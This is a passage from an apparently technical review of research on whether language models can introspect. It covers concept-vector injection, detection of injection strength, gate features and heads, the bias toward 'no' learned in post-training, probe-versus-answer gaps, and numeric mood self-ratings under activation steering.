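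The bias also casts doubt on an earlier result from the same group. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B matched Opus 4.1's 20% success rate on Lindsey's test, but only in the best of 24 combinations of layer, strength and vector type. Its rate over all conditions was 3.3%. A vector that makes the model both say "yes" and talk about the concept could produce some of these successes without the model detecting anything. When the researchers asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list, its best scores were 55.6% with two options and 18.2% with ten, not far above chance. When they injected two concepts at once, it never named both.

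Other tests of small models gave similar results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* varied the injection strength in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham interventions, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, an injected emotion made a small model significantly more likely to report a change in only one of 108 conditions. That condition was Llama at the highest of four doses. In 8 of 120 trials, it reported a change that the altered text alone did not lead it to report.

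### Comparing two strengths

Asking a model to compare two injections avoids the bias toward "yes", because an equal boost to both answers cannot change which one is more likely. Hahami and colleagues test strength judgments with a prompt that contains two numbered sentences. They inject the same concept vector into the tokens of both sentences at different strengths, for example 7 in the first and 3 in the second, and ask which has the stronger injected thought. They then swap the strengths and ask again, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores exactly 50%.

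In a March 2026 revision of their 2025 study, Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. In a second test, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, and the model identified the sentence with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%. With ten equally likely positions, an answer that is 88% accurate conveys at least 2.4 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the sentence, while a yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit. Usable information about the injection therefore reached the model's answer, although its "yes" or "no" did not reveal it.

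Both abilities appeared only when the researchers injected the vector in early layers. A plausible reason is that a late injection leaves few layers in which attention can carry information about it from the sentences to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Relative size may also matter, because activations tend to get longer with depth, so the same α is a proportionally smaller change in a late layer.

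For a choice between two alternatives, sensitivity (d′) follows from the share of correct answers, here 83%:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

which gives about 1.35. If the model's internal reading of each strength varies along a normal curve, the averages for the two strengths are 1.35 standard deviations apart. The readings overlap considerably, even in the best case.

This overlap could come from a finely graded but noisy reading, or from a crude one with few levels. The effect of the gap between strengths helps distinguish these explanations. If the model registered only whether an injection exceeded a sharp threshold, it could tell two strengths apart only when they fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and it would then do so easily, however close they were. If its reading instead rose steadily with strength but contained some noise, strengths further apart would be easier to distinguish.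 The model found wider gaps easier, which points to graded sensitivity.

However, the pairs in the revised study were 2 and 6, 3 and 5, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. A single threshold between 4 and 5 would separate all of them. If that threshold were slightly blurred, 3 and 7 would also be easier to distinguish than 3 and 5, because 7 would exceed it more reliably than 5 would. A stronger test would use neighbouring pairs, such as 2 and 4, 4 and 6, and 6 and 8. A model with one threshold should do well on only one or two of these, while a model with a graded reading could do fairly well on all three.

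The follow-up study covered a wider range of injection strengths, comparing 1 with 5, 2 with 10, and 10 with 50. A single sharp threshold could not separate both 2 from 10 and 10 from 50, but the published accuracies combine all three pairs. At their best settings, Gemma models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters picked the stronger injection of abstract concepts about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time.

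Averaged over all settings, accuracy was much lower, at 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1% for untrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These averages are all below chance. The researchers swapped the strengths, so a habit of choosing one position cannot explain this. At some settings, the models must have chosen the weaker injection more often than the stronger one. A reliably wrong choice would still be a kind of sensitivity, since it carries as much information as a reliably right one. But an overseer would need to know the layer and strength in advance to tell whether to reverse the model's answer.

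These comparisons also may not count as introspection. Adding a vector to a sentence's tokens in an early layer is much like changing the words, so a model could pick out the stranger sentence without representing anything about its own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence for a similar objection, that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. If the model is responding to the strangeness of the text, its report may still be finely graded, but this would be a form of substitution.

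### Naming a strength

Comparing two strengths is easier than naming one on a scale. A person can often tell which of two suitcases is heavier without being able to say how much either weighs. Similarly, a model comparing two strengths only has to rank two readings from the same prompt. Naming a strength, as a confidence rating requires, is harder because the model has to match a single reading to a label, and do so the same way in every conversation.

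In the first version of their study, Hahami and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that injection strengths from 1 to 5 were weak, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 15 strong, and 15 or more very strong, then asked it to classify an injection by strength. They report an accuracy of up to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing.

This result does not show that the model can name a strength. The researchers used only three strengths (4, 9 and 16), and the model scored 70% in a condition where the strength was always 9. The right answer there was always "moderate", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100% without sensing anything. Over all conditions, Llama was right in only 18.3% of trials. Only three labels were ever correct, and always giving any one of them would have scored 33%. Incoherent replies counted as wrong, which may explain some of the shortfall.

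Accuracy on this task also rose as the researchers moved the injection from layer 9 to layer 18, whereas the comparison worked only with early injections. The two scores probably do not measure the same ability.

A better test would inject many strengths in random order and ask for a rating each time. Quantization would be likely if the ratings rose in a few flat steps and the model could still tell apart two strengths it had rated the same. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* used four doses and asked for an intensity rating with each report, but it measured detection and identification using only the model's other answers. One of its models, Qwen2.5-32B, answered in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed, so that answer carried no information about the dose.

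### Learning labels from examples

Instead of describing a scale in words, researchers can teach it through examples. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They then projected this average, h̄, onto a chosen direction w:

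score = w · h̄

Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0. The model saw a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one. The labels were described to it only as a score of its "brain" activation.

Accuracy improved with the number of examples. Models learned fastest when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. They also did fairly well on principal components, which are directions along which activations vary a lot, and did better on components that explained more of the variation. Their accuracy remained well below that of an ideal observer, a linear classifier with access to all the activations. The models could therefore report only part of what their activations contained.

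This design cannot show that models quantize their internal states, because the researchers split a continuous score into two labels themselves and asked the model which one applied. They also ran a version with eight labels, and they give results for it on a different task, in which the model has to push its activations toward a given label.

Success in this task also doesn't prove that a model reads its activations. The sentence determines the activations, so the model could instead learn which kinds of sentence get a 1. This is especially easy when the label roughly means "moral".

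### Two, three and four labels

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, varied the number of labels and tried to rule out reliance on the text. They gave models questions with a false suggestion, such as that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. As the model reasoned toward its answer, they measured how strongly its activations encoded "Paris" and "New York". They inserted each activation into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something, and checked whether the description mentioned the city. The share of activations that produced a mention gave a continuous score, which they call belief dominance.

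They then grouped the scores with a clustering algorithm and numbered the groups from low to high. After seeing 30 labelled questions, the model had to predict the label for new ones without answering them. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns are calculated for two imaginary reporters.

| Labels | Chance | True answer ("Paris") | False suggestion ("New York") | Graded reporter | Two-level reporter |
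|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

For the true answer, Llama beat chance by 17 points with two labels, 13 with three and 3 with four. For the false suggestion, it beat chance by 18, 21 and 13 points. These results might seem to mean that the model can distinguish only two or three levels of its internal state, at least for the true answer.

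The imaginary reporters show why this does not follow. Each has an internal reading that correlates at 0.5 with the true score. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and groups of equal size. The graded reporter sorts its reading into as many levels as there are labels. The two-level reporter detects only whether its reading is above or below the middle, and always gives the highest or lowest label. Their accuracies are almost identical because noise hides the finer distinctions. Since accuracy falls with more labels for both reporters, the fall cannot show how many levels a model distinguishes. Llama's accuracy of 0.28 is lower than either reporter's, but working out from examples what four labels mean may also be harder for a model.

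Chance is also a low standard when some labels are more common than others. With three labels, the scores that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues give for a constant answer imply that the most common label covered up to about 56% of the test questions. Always giving that label would have given a higher accuracy than any they report for this task. Their second measure, macro-F1, counts each label equally, so it penalises this strategy. The Llama and Gemma models scored 0.40 to 0.46 on it, against at most 0.24 for a constant answer, so they had learned something about the labels.

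Models mislabelled 63% of the questions whose scores were close to a boundary between labels, but only 32% of those further away. This suggests that the researchers divided a continuous quantity at arbitrary points.

An injection experiment provides the best evidence that the labels depend on internal states. The researchers left the text unchanged but added an activation that encoded the false suggestion. Gemma then gave that suggestion the highest label on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Averaged over both models and both beliefs, reported labels moved 0.52 steps in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an activation encoding something unrelated. The researchers note that they chose the injected activation with the same measure that defined the labels, and that the model could be processing the injected content in the ordinary way, without monitoring itself. They also used only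 one injection strength, so the experiment does not show whether the reported label would rise gradually or jump as the injection grew stronger.

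## Why can a graded internal change come out as yes or no?

Researchers can inject a concept vector at any strength, but a model asked whether it detects an injected thought has to answer yes or no. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the injection leads to the answer in Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma at layer 37 and strength 4, and asked it 100 times per concept, at temperature 1, whether it detected an injection. Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of these trials and in none of the control trials. It never detected 63 of the concepts, and it detected 55 at least 90% of the time. For the other 382, the same vector at the same strength sometimes produced a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The probability of a "yes" therefore varies by degrees, which a single answer can't show.

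The perfect control result depends on the trial number in the prompt. Each question began with a trial number from 1 to 10, and some higher numbers made Gemma report injections that had not happened. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produced a report about apples.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma that affect detection by replacing the output of one MLP at a time with its average output without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the output of whole attention modules had little effect.

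They then broke the MLPs down into features with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using a very large number of units. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. Its direct push on the answer is

push = activity × (feature's direction · (direction for "Yes" − direction for "No"))

Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features with the most negative push, which they call gates. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active around emphatic uses of "no", such as "a resounding NO".

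Hundreds of thousands of other features become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they act to suppress the gates. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers, and most are in the first layers after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Others, such as features for interjections in informal writing, respond to many concepts.

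On this account, an injection activates the carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and Gemma becomes less likely to say "No". The researchers tested this by resetting features in injected runs to their normal values and by copying values from injected runs into normal runs.

| Features changed | Detection after resetting them in injected runs | Detection after copying them into normal runs |
|---|---|---|
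| Gates (up to 200) | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Rises to at most 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | Rises to about 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most favour "Yes" | Hardly changes | Stays near zero |

Resetting a gate restores the high activity it has without an injection, which is why detection falls. The last row suggests that Gemma says "yes" mainly because the push toward "No" has weakened, and that features promoting "Yes" contribute little. The gates are only part of the mechanism, since copying their values produced fewer detections than a real injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also notes that a transcoder only approximates the model, so its features may not exactly match the model's computation.

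### Does gate activity fall smoothly or jump?

The top gate is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector. Macar and colleagues describe the plot as an inverted V, which indicates a gradual fall. They also report a correlation of −0.851 between gate activity and the size of the injection. That correlation alone doesn't rule out a sudden drop, because a single step down halfway through an evenly spread range of injection sizes would give a correlation of −0.87.

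For six concepts injected at strength 4, the injection reduced the top gate's activity without eliminating it, which is further evidence for a gradual fall. The gate's activity was between about 1,700 and 2,300, and resetting the evidence carriers raised it to between 3,800 and 5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of the carriers also raised it substantially.

Gemma's answers about the same six concepts differed far more than the gate's activity did. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. The gate's activity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in detection (a correlation of −0.228), so other gates and later layers must contribute.

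The softmax can also turn a gradual internal change into a steep change in answers. If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, then

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". As d rises in even steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the probability of "Yes" goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Sampled answers would show an S-shaped rise in the share of "yes", while greedy decoding would switch from "No" to "Yes" at zero.

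Macar and colleagues found an S-shaped curve of this kind. They built artificial vectors along a line from the average of the rarely detected concepts to the average of the often detected ones and beyond. Gemma's detection rate reached 50% slightly past the often-detected average. They call this a threshold model, but a smoothly rising logit would produce the same curve without an abrupt switch inside the model.

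Whether the model answers "yes" also depends heavily on the direction of the change, not just its size. Concepts with longer vectors were detected slightly less often, with a rank correlation of −0.151. The answer is therefore at best a coarse report of how strongly the model responds to a change, rather than how large the change is.

### A learned bias toward "no"

Post-training creates much of this bias. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and 39.5% to 41.7% of injected ones, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. Its top gate also showed a much weaker inverted V.

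Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, OLMo reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often in injected trials than in control trials. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, it reported them 9.8 points more often in injected trials. The researchers reproduced the effect by running DPO on 5,000 pairs of replies, which gave a difference of 14.4 points. The difference almost disappeared when they randomly swapped the better and worse replies.

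They also weakened the bias in the finished Gemma model by removing a direction associated with refusing harmful requests from its activations. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Removing the direction may have only lowered the amount of evidence Gemma needed before saying "yes", without making it more sensitive to injections. The new rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. The original model's observed false-alarm rate of zero gives no finite d′, but if its true rate was one in a thousand, its d′ was also about 1.8.

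In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector to improve detection and added it at layer 29. Detection of 100 new concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. Gemma therefore had usable information that its default answers left out. But the vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. When the researchers inserted replies that Gemma had not written, it recognised 36.3% of them as foreign without the vector and 16.1% with it.

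### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* separates reporting that something changed from reporting where it changed. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector to one word's activation or change nothing, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They take the allowed answer with the highest logit, so the model cannot infer the injection from text it has already written.

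They studied attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module. In each of three models, they searched for 32 middle-layer heads that would most increase or reduce reports of a change. They call these gate heads. As in the Gemma experiments, they reset the heads in injected runs and copied the heads' values from injected runs into normal runs.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
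|---|---|---|---|
| "None", with an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None", with an injection and gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| A word named, without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| A word named, without an injection but with injected gate values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

In a later layer of each model, one or two router heads help select which word the model names. The researchers used a crossed patching test to separate the two roles. In a run without an injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

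Location information was not enough to produce a report. When the researchers reset the gate heads in an injected run but left the injected values in the router heads, the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials. The roles of the gate and router heads overlap somewhat, because changing the router heads also affected how often the models named any word.

This experiment can't show whether gate heads turn a graded signal into a yes or no, because the eleven allowed answers were discrete and the researchers used only one injection strength per model. They also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the accuracy figures overstate how well the models would locate an arbitrary concept.

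The results support the finding that direction matters. When random vectors of the same length replaced the concept vectors, Qwen located 0.8% of them and Gemma located none. For concepts that the models located well, the main part of the change that the gate heads read was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as for concepts they located poorly, but it was 1.2 to 1.8 times as strong along the direction the heads were reading.

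Attention heads matter here even though removing whole attention modules barely affected Gemma 3 27B. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this discrepancy. A change to one word in a list can affect the answer only if attention carries information about it to the end of the prompt.

### When the probability changes but the answer stays "no"

A model's printed answer can stay the same while the probability of that answer changes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vectors and asked about the injection, so the model had to rely on information stored from the earlier text. They recorded the probability of "yes" as the next word after "The answer is".

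| Prompt | Without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with an explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how information about a model's earlier internal states can reach its later computation, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's concept injection study. Filler text of the same length had only a small effect with this question.

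If half of all trials contain an injection, a sampled answer gives less than 0.0001 bits of information about whether there was one when the prompt contains only the question, and about 0.21 bits when it also includes the document. The 39.9% is an average over nine concepts, so it could combine high probabilities for some with low ones for others. If the probability were 39.9% for every concept, greedy decoding would produce "no" every time.

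Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. In injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late fall in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even in trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was far higher than in control trials. The size of this increase is uncertain, because Lederman and Mahowald report 10 to 1,000 times in their main text but a million times or more in an appendix. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injections generally lowered the ratio.

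These results are consistent with a learned bias that overrides earlier evidence, but the logit lens does not show what the model would have answered if it had stopped at layer 60. Later layers still process the vectors from that layer, and the output matrix is designed to read only the final layer's vectors. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not change the late layers to test whether those layers suppress a "yes".

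An injection can also make "yes" less likely. With a poetic text about attention and memory in the prompt, Qwen's probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document raised the probability of a false "yes" to 97%. The published accuracy implies that with an injection, the probability of "yes" was lower, at about 73%.

So an injection may partly disturb whichever answer the prompt favours, instead of always adding evidence for "yes". This cannot be a general effect, since injections changed answer probabilities by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. But on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points.

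### Detecting a change without identifying it

To test their view that models detect a change without reliably identifying it, Lederman and Mahowald tried to alter one ability without the other. In one experiment, they replaced the model's first reply before the question, "Ok.", with the injected concept, such as "Bread." At layer 35, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points, and neither model reported an injection in control trials.

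In another experiment, the injection stopped just before Qwen's reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers. Many correct identifications may therefore come from the vector pushing the model to write about the concept after it has already reported a change.

If the detector responds only to unusualness, and not to which concept is present, a "yes" that doesn't name the concept may accurately report the detector's output. The missing concept would then not be evidence that reporting had merged finer states, although the report could still leave out the degree of unusualness.

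Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about which concept was injected persists inside the model. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a list and read its choice at layer 62 with the logit lens. With the explanatory document, this readout recovered 1.05 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine concepts, slightly more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can convey. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them as such, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

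### What a gap between a probe and an answer shows

A probe can often locate a change that the model fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this gap at several stages of OLMo 3 32B's training. The model read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to every word of one sentence. They asked the model which sentence had changed and took the digit with the highest logit as its answer. A linear probe predicted the sentence from the layer 24 activation at the end of the same prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

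| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in pretraining, the injection's location could be recovered almost perfectly from the activations, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The researchers tested every list with the injection at each of the nine positions. The model probably ignored the injection and gave the same digit each time for a given list, which would score exactly 11.1%.

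The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model answered without any examples. The model may also not understand the question this early in training. It could lack a connection between the location information and the digits, and then nothing would be suppressing a correct answer.

In the released base model, the gap was 9.5 percentage points when the researchers injected at layer 0 and 45.4 points at layer 6. They chose layer 0 because it gave the most accurate answers, so 89.6% is a best case. A poor score at layer 6 does not prove that the model is generally unable to locate a change.

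A probe can decode information from an untrained network, so decoding it doesn't show that the network knows it. On OLMo's randomly initialised weights, a probe located the changed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In another test, the researchers gave three random networks a list of sentences without a question and injected a vector eight times as long as a typical activation. A probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. These networks had learned nothing, so the trace came from the way a transformer passes information between tokens.

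The trace was also graded. In the random networks, accuracy just after the list rose from 12.2% at strength 1 to 16.9%, 27.4% and 31.5% at strengths 2, 4 and 8. A later stage of a model could use that gradation, but only experiments that change the activations, like those on the gates, could show whether it does.

A gap is not evidence of quantization either, because the model's answer may depend on something else or contain noise. Also, the answer in this task was a location, which has no natural order from low to high.

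OLMo's results also complicate the earlier finding about random vectors. At layer 6, the released base model located random vectors 32.6% of the time, not far below its 42.8% for concept vectors. Random vectors may have been easier to locate here because Rubin and colleagues changed every word in a sentence, while the router-head experiment changed one token.

### A learned threshold or a forced choice?

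A model's yes-or-no reports could reflect a threshold it learned in training, so that it answers "no" until graded evidence is strong enough to overcome a bias toward that answer. They could also result from the question, which gives the model no way to express a degree.

The experiments on Gemma are good evidence for the bias, because both post-training and direct changes to the gates affect how often it outputs "yes". They are weaker evidence that the model itself turns a graded internal change into two states. The top gate still varies by degrees, and Qwen's final probability of "yes" can take intermediate values, so some of the gradation remains until the output token is selected.

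The format of the question also matters. When Macar and colleagues required a fixed line reading "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No", Gemma detected fewer injections, although the larger Qwen3-235B did not. Wording can have a large effect even when the allowed answers stay the same. Without a document, the model's accuracy on Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' question about an injected thought was 50.1%, where 50% is chance. Asking instead whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" raised it to 68%. The model could answer that question from the concept's prominence alone, so the gain may not mean it recognised an intervention.

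The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The question limits the report to two labels, and training and the prompt determine how much evidence the model needs before it switches from "no" to "yes". If the bias toward "no" is strong enough, nearly every injection produces "no", and the answer conveys far less than the one bit the question allows.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for both a strength rating and a yes-or-no answer at each injection strength. If a threshold inside the model removes the gradation, the ratings should jump at about the strength where "no" becomes "yes". If the two-answer format removes it, the ratings should rise steadily, even across strengths that all produce "no". Macar and colleagues varied the injection strength, but they asked Gemma only whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

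## Do numeric ratings of mood track the state they name?

A rating scale allows for degrees, unlike a yes-or-no question about an injected thought. Psychologists have used such scales for almost a century to follow people's moods, and Martorell (2026) tried them on language models in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. *Don't Ask*, the revised version that Martorell and Bianchi published in October, found that the ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. The first version, from March 2026, had concluded that small models can track their own emotional states.

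### How the first version measured mood

Martorell's main model was Llama 3.2 3B. It held 40 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a human user, on everyday topics such as trip planning, a noisy neighbour and recovery from burnout. After each reply, Martorell asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9" and, in separate questions, how interested, focused and impulsive it was. The model never saw its earlier ratings, so it could not repeat them to stay consistent.

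Martorell measured each of the four states internally with a probe. To build the wellbeing probe, Martorell had the model answer about 20 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of replies. The probe score of a reply in a conversation is its average activation projected onto that direction, averaged over five neighbouring layers. Martorell scored the reply just before the rating question, so the question could not affect the score.

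To validate the probes, Martorell used them to score 40 short first-person texts per state, half expressing each extreme. The model under study had not written these texts. The two halves' average scores were 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations apart. This slightly overstates the separation, because Martorell also used the texts to choose the layer that separated them best.

The probes may respond to writing style as well as mood. The instructions for sadness specified "subdued, heavy, reflective wording", those for boredom specified minimal replies, and those for interest encouraged the model to elaborate. The interest probe could therefore partly measure how much a reply elaborates, which the model can also see in the text. Martorell acknowledges that the probes may mix emotion with style or persona.

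### Ratings that followed the probes

Under greedy decoding, the 40 conversations produced only 1.1 to 3.9 different ratings at a typical turn, depending on the state. From the fourth turn on, the model gave the same focus rating in every conversation. The entropy of the ratings was between 0.03 and 1.1 bits.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raised the entropy to between 0.68 and 2.1 bits, but most of the extra variety probably came from chance in the draw. When a sampled rating was one point higher, the expected-value rating (the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities) was only 0.02 to 0.27 points higher.

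The expected-value ratings had an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits. To find out whether this variety was informative, Martorell compared them with the probe scores:

| State | Rank correlation, all turns | R², all turns | Rank correlation, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

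R² here is the share of the variation in ratings that the best-fitting non-decreasing curve explains. The curve can have steps, so a high R² shows that ratings rise consistently with the probe, but a model that perfectly sorted the probe's values into a few labels could also score 1. Such a flexible curve also fits some chance patterns. Random directions scored 0.03 to 0.11, so the 0.12 for focus is unimpressive, although Martorell found the difference statistically significant.

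Ratings and probe scores were already significantly associated at the first turn for every state except focus. Upward drift in both during a conversation can't explain this first-turn association, though it could make them correlate over all turns even if neither depended on the other.

Martorell then steered the model along each probe's direction. From the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering, the average rating rose by about 3.2 points for focus, 2.0 for interest, 1.5 for wellbeing and 0.5 for impulsivity. Martorell took this as evidence that the ratings depend causally on the states.

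In Llama 3.1 8B, R² reached 0.90 for wellbeing and 0.93 for interest. But the same model's ratings of impulsivity barely correlated with the probe (0.07), and its ratings of focus correlated negatively (−0.23). Martorell reports that average R² rose from 0.12 to 0.37 to 0.61 across Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Those averages exclude two cases in which steering moved the rating in the wrong direction, both with an R² near zero. With them included, the averages are 0.09, 0.37 and 0.46, so most of the gain came between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

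Steering could also strengthen the relationship. As Martorell steered the 3B model from distracted toward focused, R² for wellbeing rose from 0.30 to 0.76. But the probe scores for wellbeing also became more varied, and a wider range of states is easier to rank even if the accuracy of the reports stays the same. Martorell acknowledges that this could explain the increase. The result is therefore weak evidence that steering improved the model's access to its state.

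### Reading the probe before and after the question

The October version covered eight models (three Llama, four Gemma and one Qwen) with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 ten-turn conversations, some on topics chosen to push the model toward one end of a scale. Martorell and Bianchi read the probes at several points, including the reply before the question and the start of the model's answer. They also adjusted for the turn number and looked at variation within each conversation.

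Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the probe explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 8.4% when read after it. Among the combinations with a positive and significant association, the figures were 2.0% and 13.6%, but selecting the significant cases inflates both.

The ratings followed the probe score much more closely when it was measured after the question than before it, so coarse ratings cannot explain the weak result before the question. The question seems to change the state, since the probe score after it differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

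Asking the question changed the order of the scores as well as shifting them. The probe score at the start of one ordinary reply correlated with the score at the start of the next at about 0.52, averaged over the 32 combinations. The score after the question correlated with the score at the start of that same next reply at only about 0.12 on average.

Some of the earlier state persists after the question. Across conversations, the correlation between the rating and the probe score after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 in turns 7 to 10. If each question had replaced the state entirely, the correlation would not have changed with the length of the conversation.

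### What the control questions showed

To test whether questions about feelings have a special effect, Martorell and Bianchi also asked for ratings of length and formality. As further controls, they asked how the model had felt while writing its last reply, how the assistant felt (in the third person) and how the user felt. All six kinds of question shifted the probe readings by a similar amount, with medians between 2.8 and 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the questions made the model look less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive, whatever their topic.

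The answer format is a plausible cause of part of the shift. In the March version, the rating question required the model to output only a number, and the instructions used to build the bored and impulsive ends of the probes discouraged long or careful replies. A probe trained on such contrasts could register the preparation of a one-digit answer as boredom or impulsiveness. That part of the shift would then reflect the kind of reply the model is about to write and have little to do with mood.

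The rating was nevertheless tied to its own question. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rose for each standard deviation of the probe score, averaged over the eight models:

| State | Probe read after its own question | After the length question | After the formality question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Interest | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Focus | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
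| Impulsivity | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Timing might also explain the weak link with the earlier state. The question is about "right now", so a model could answer it correctly without describing its state during the previous reply. Asking about that reply instead barely strengthened the link. The association with the earlier probe score was 0.11 for wellbeing, about the same as before, and rose from 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the other three states.

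The stronger association after the question has two possible explanations. The model may be reporting a state that the question has just produced, in which case the rating is a fair answer to the question. Or the activations at the start of the answer may already encode the number the model is about to print. If the probe picks up some of that encoding, it would agree with the rating because it partly measures the rating itself.

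### Where steering has its effect

Steering also looks different once researchers vary where they apply it. In Llama 3B, Martorell and Bianchi added each probe's direction throughout the replayed conversation, only before the question, or only from the question onward. The table shows how many points the rating rose between negative and positive steering:

| State | Whole replay | Before the question | From the question on |
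|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question had almost no effect on three of the four ratings, although it moved the probe score of the preceding reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation. It had about 29% of the full effect on the fourth rating, focus, but steering only the last reply changed that rating by just 0.05 points.

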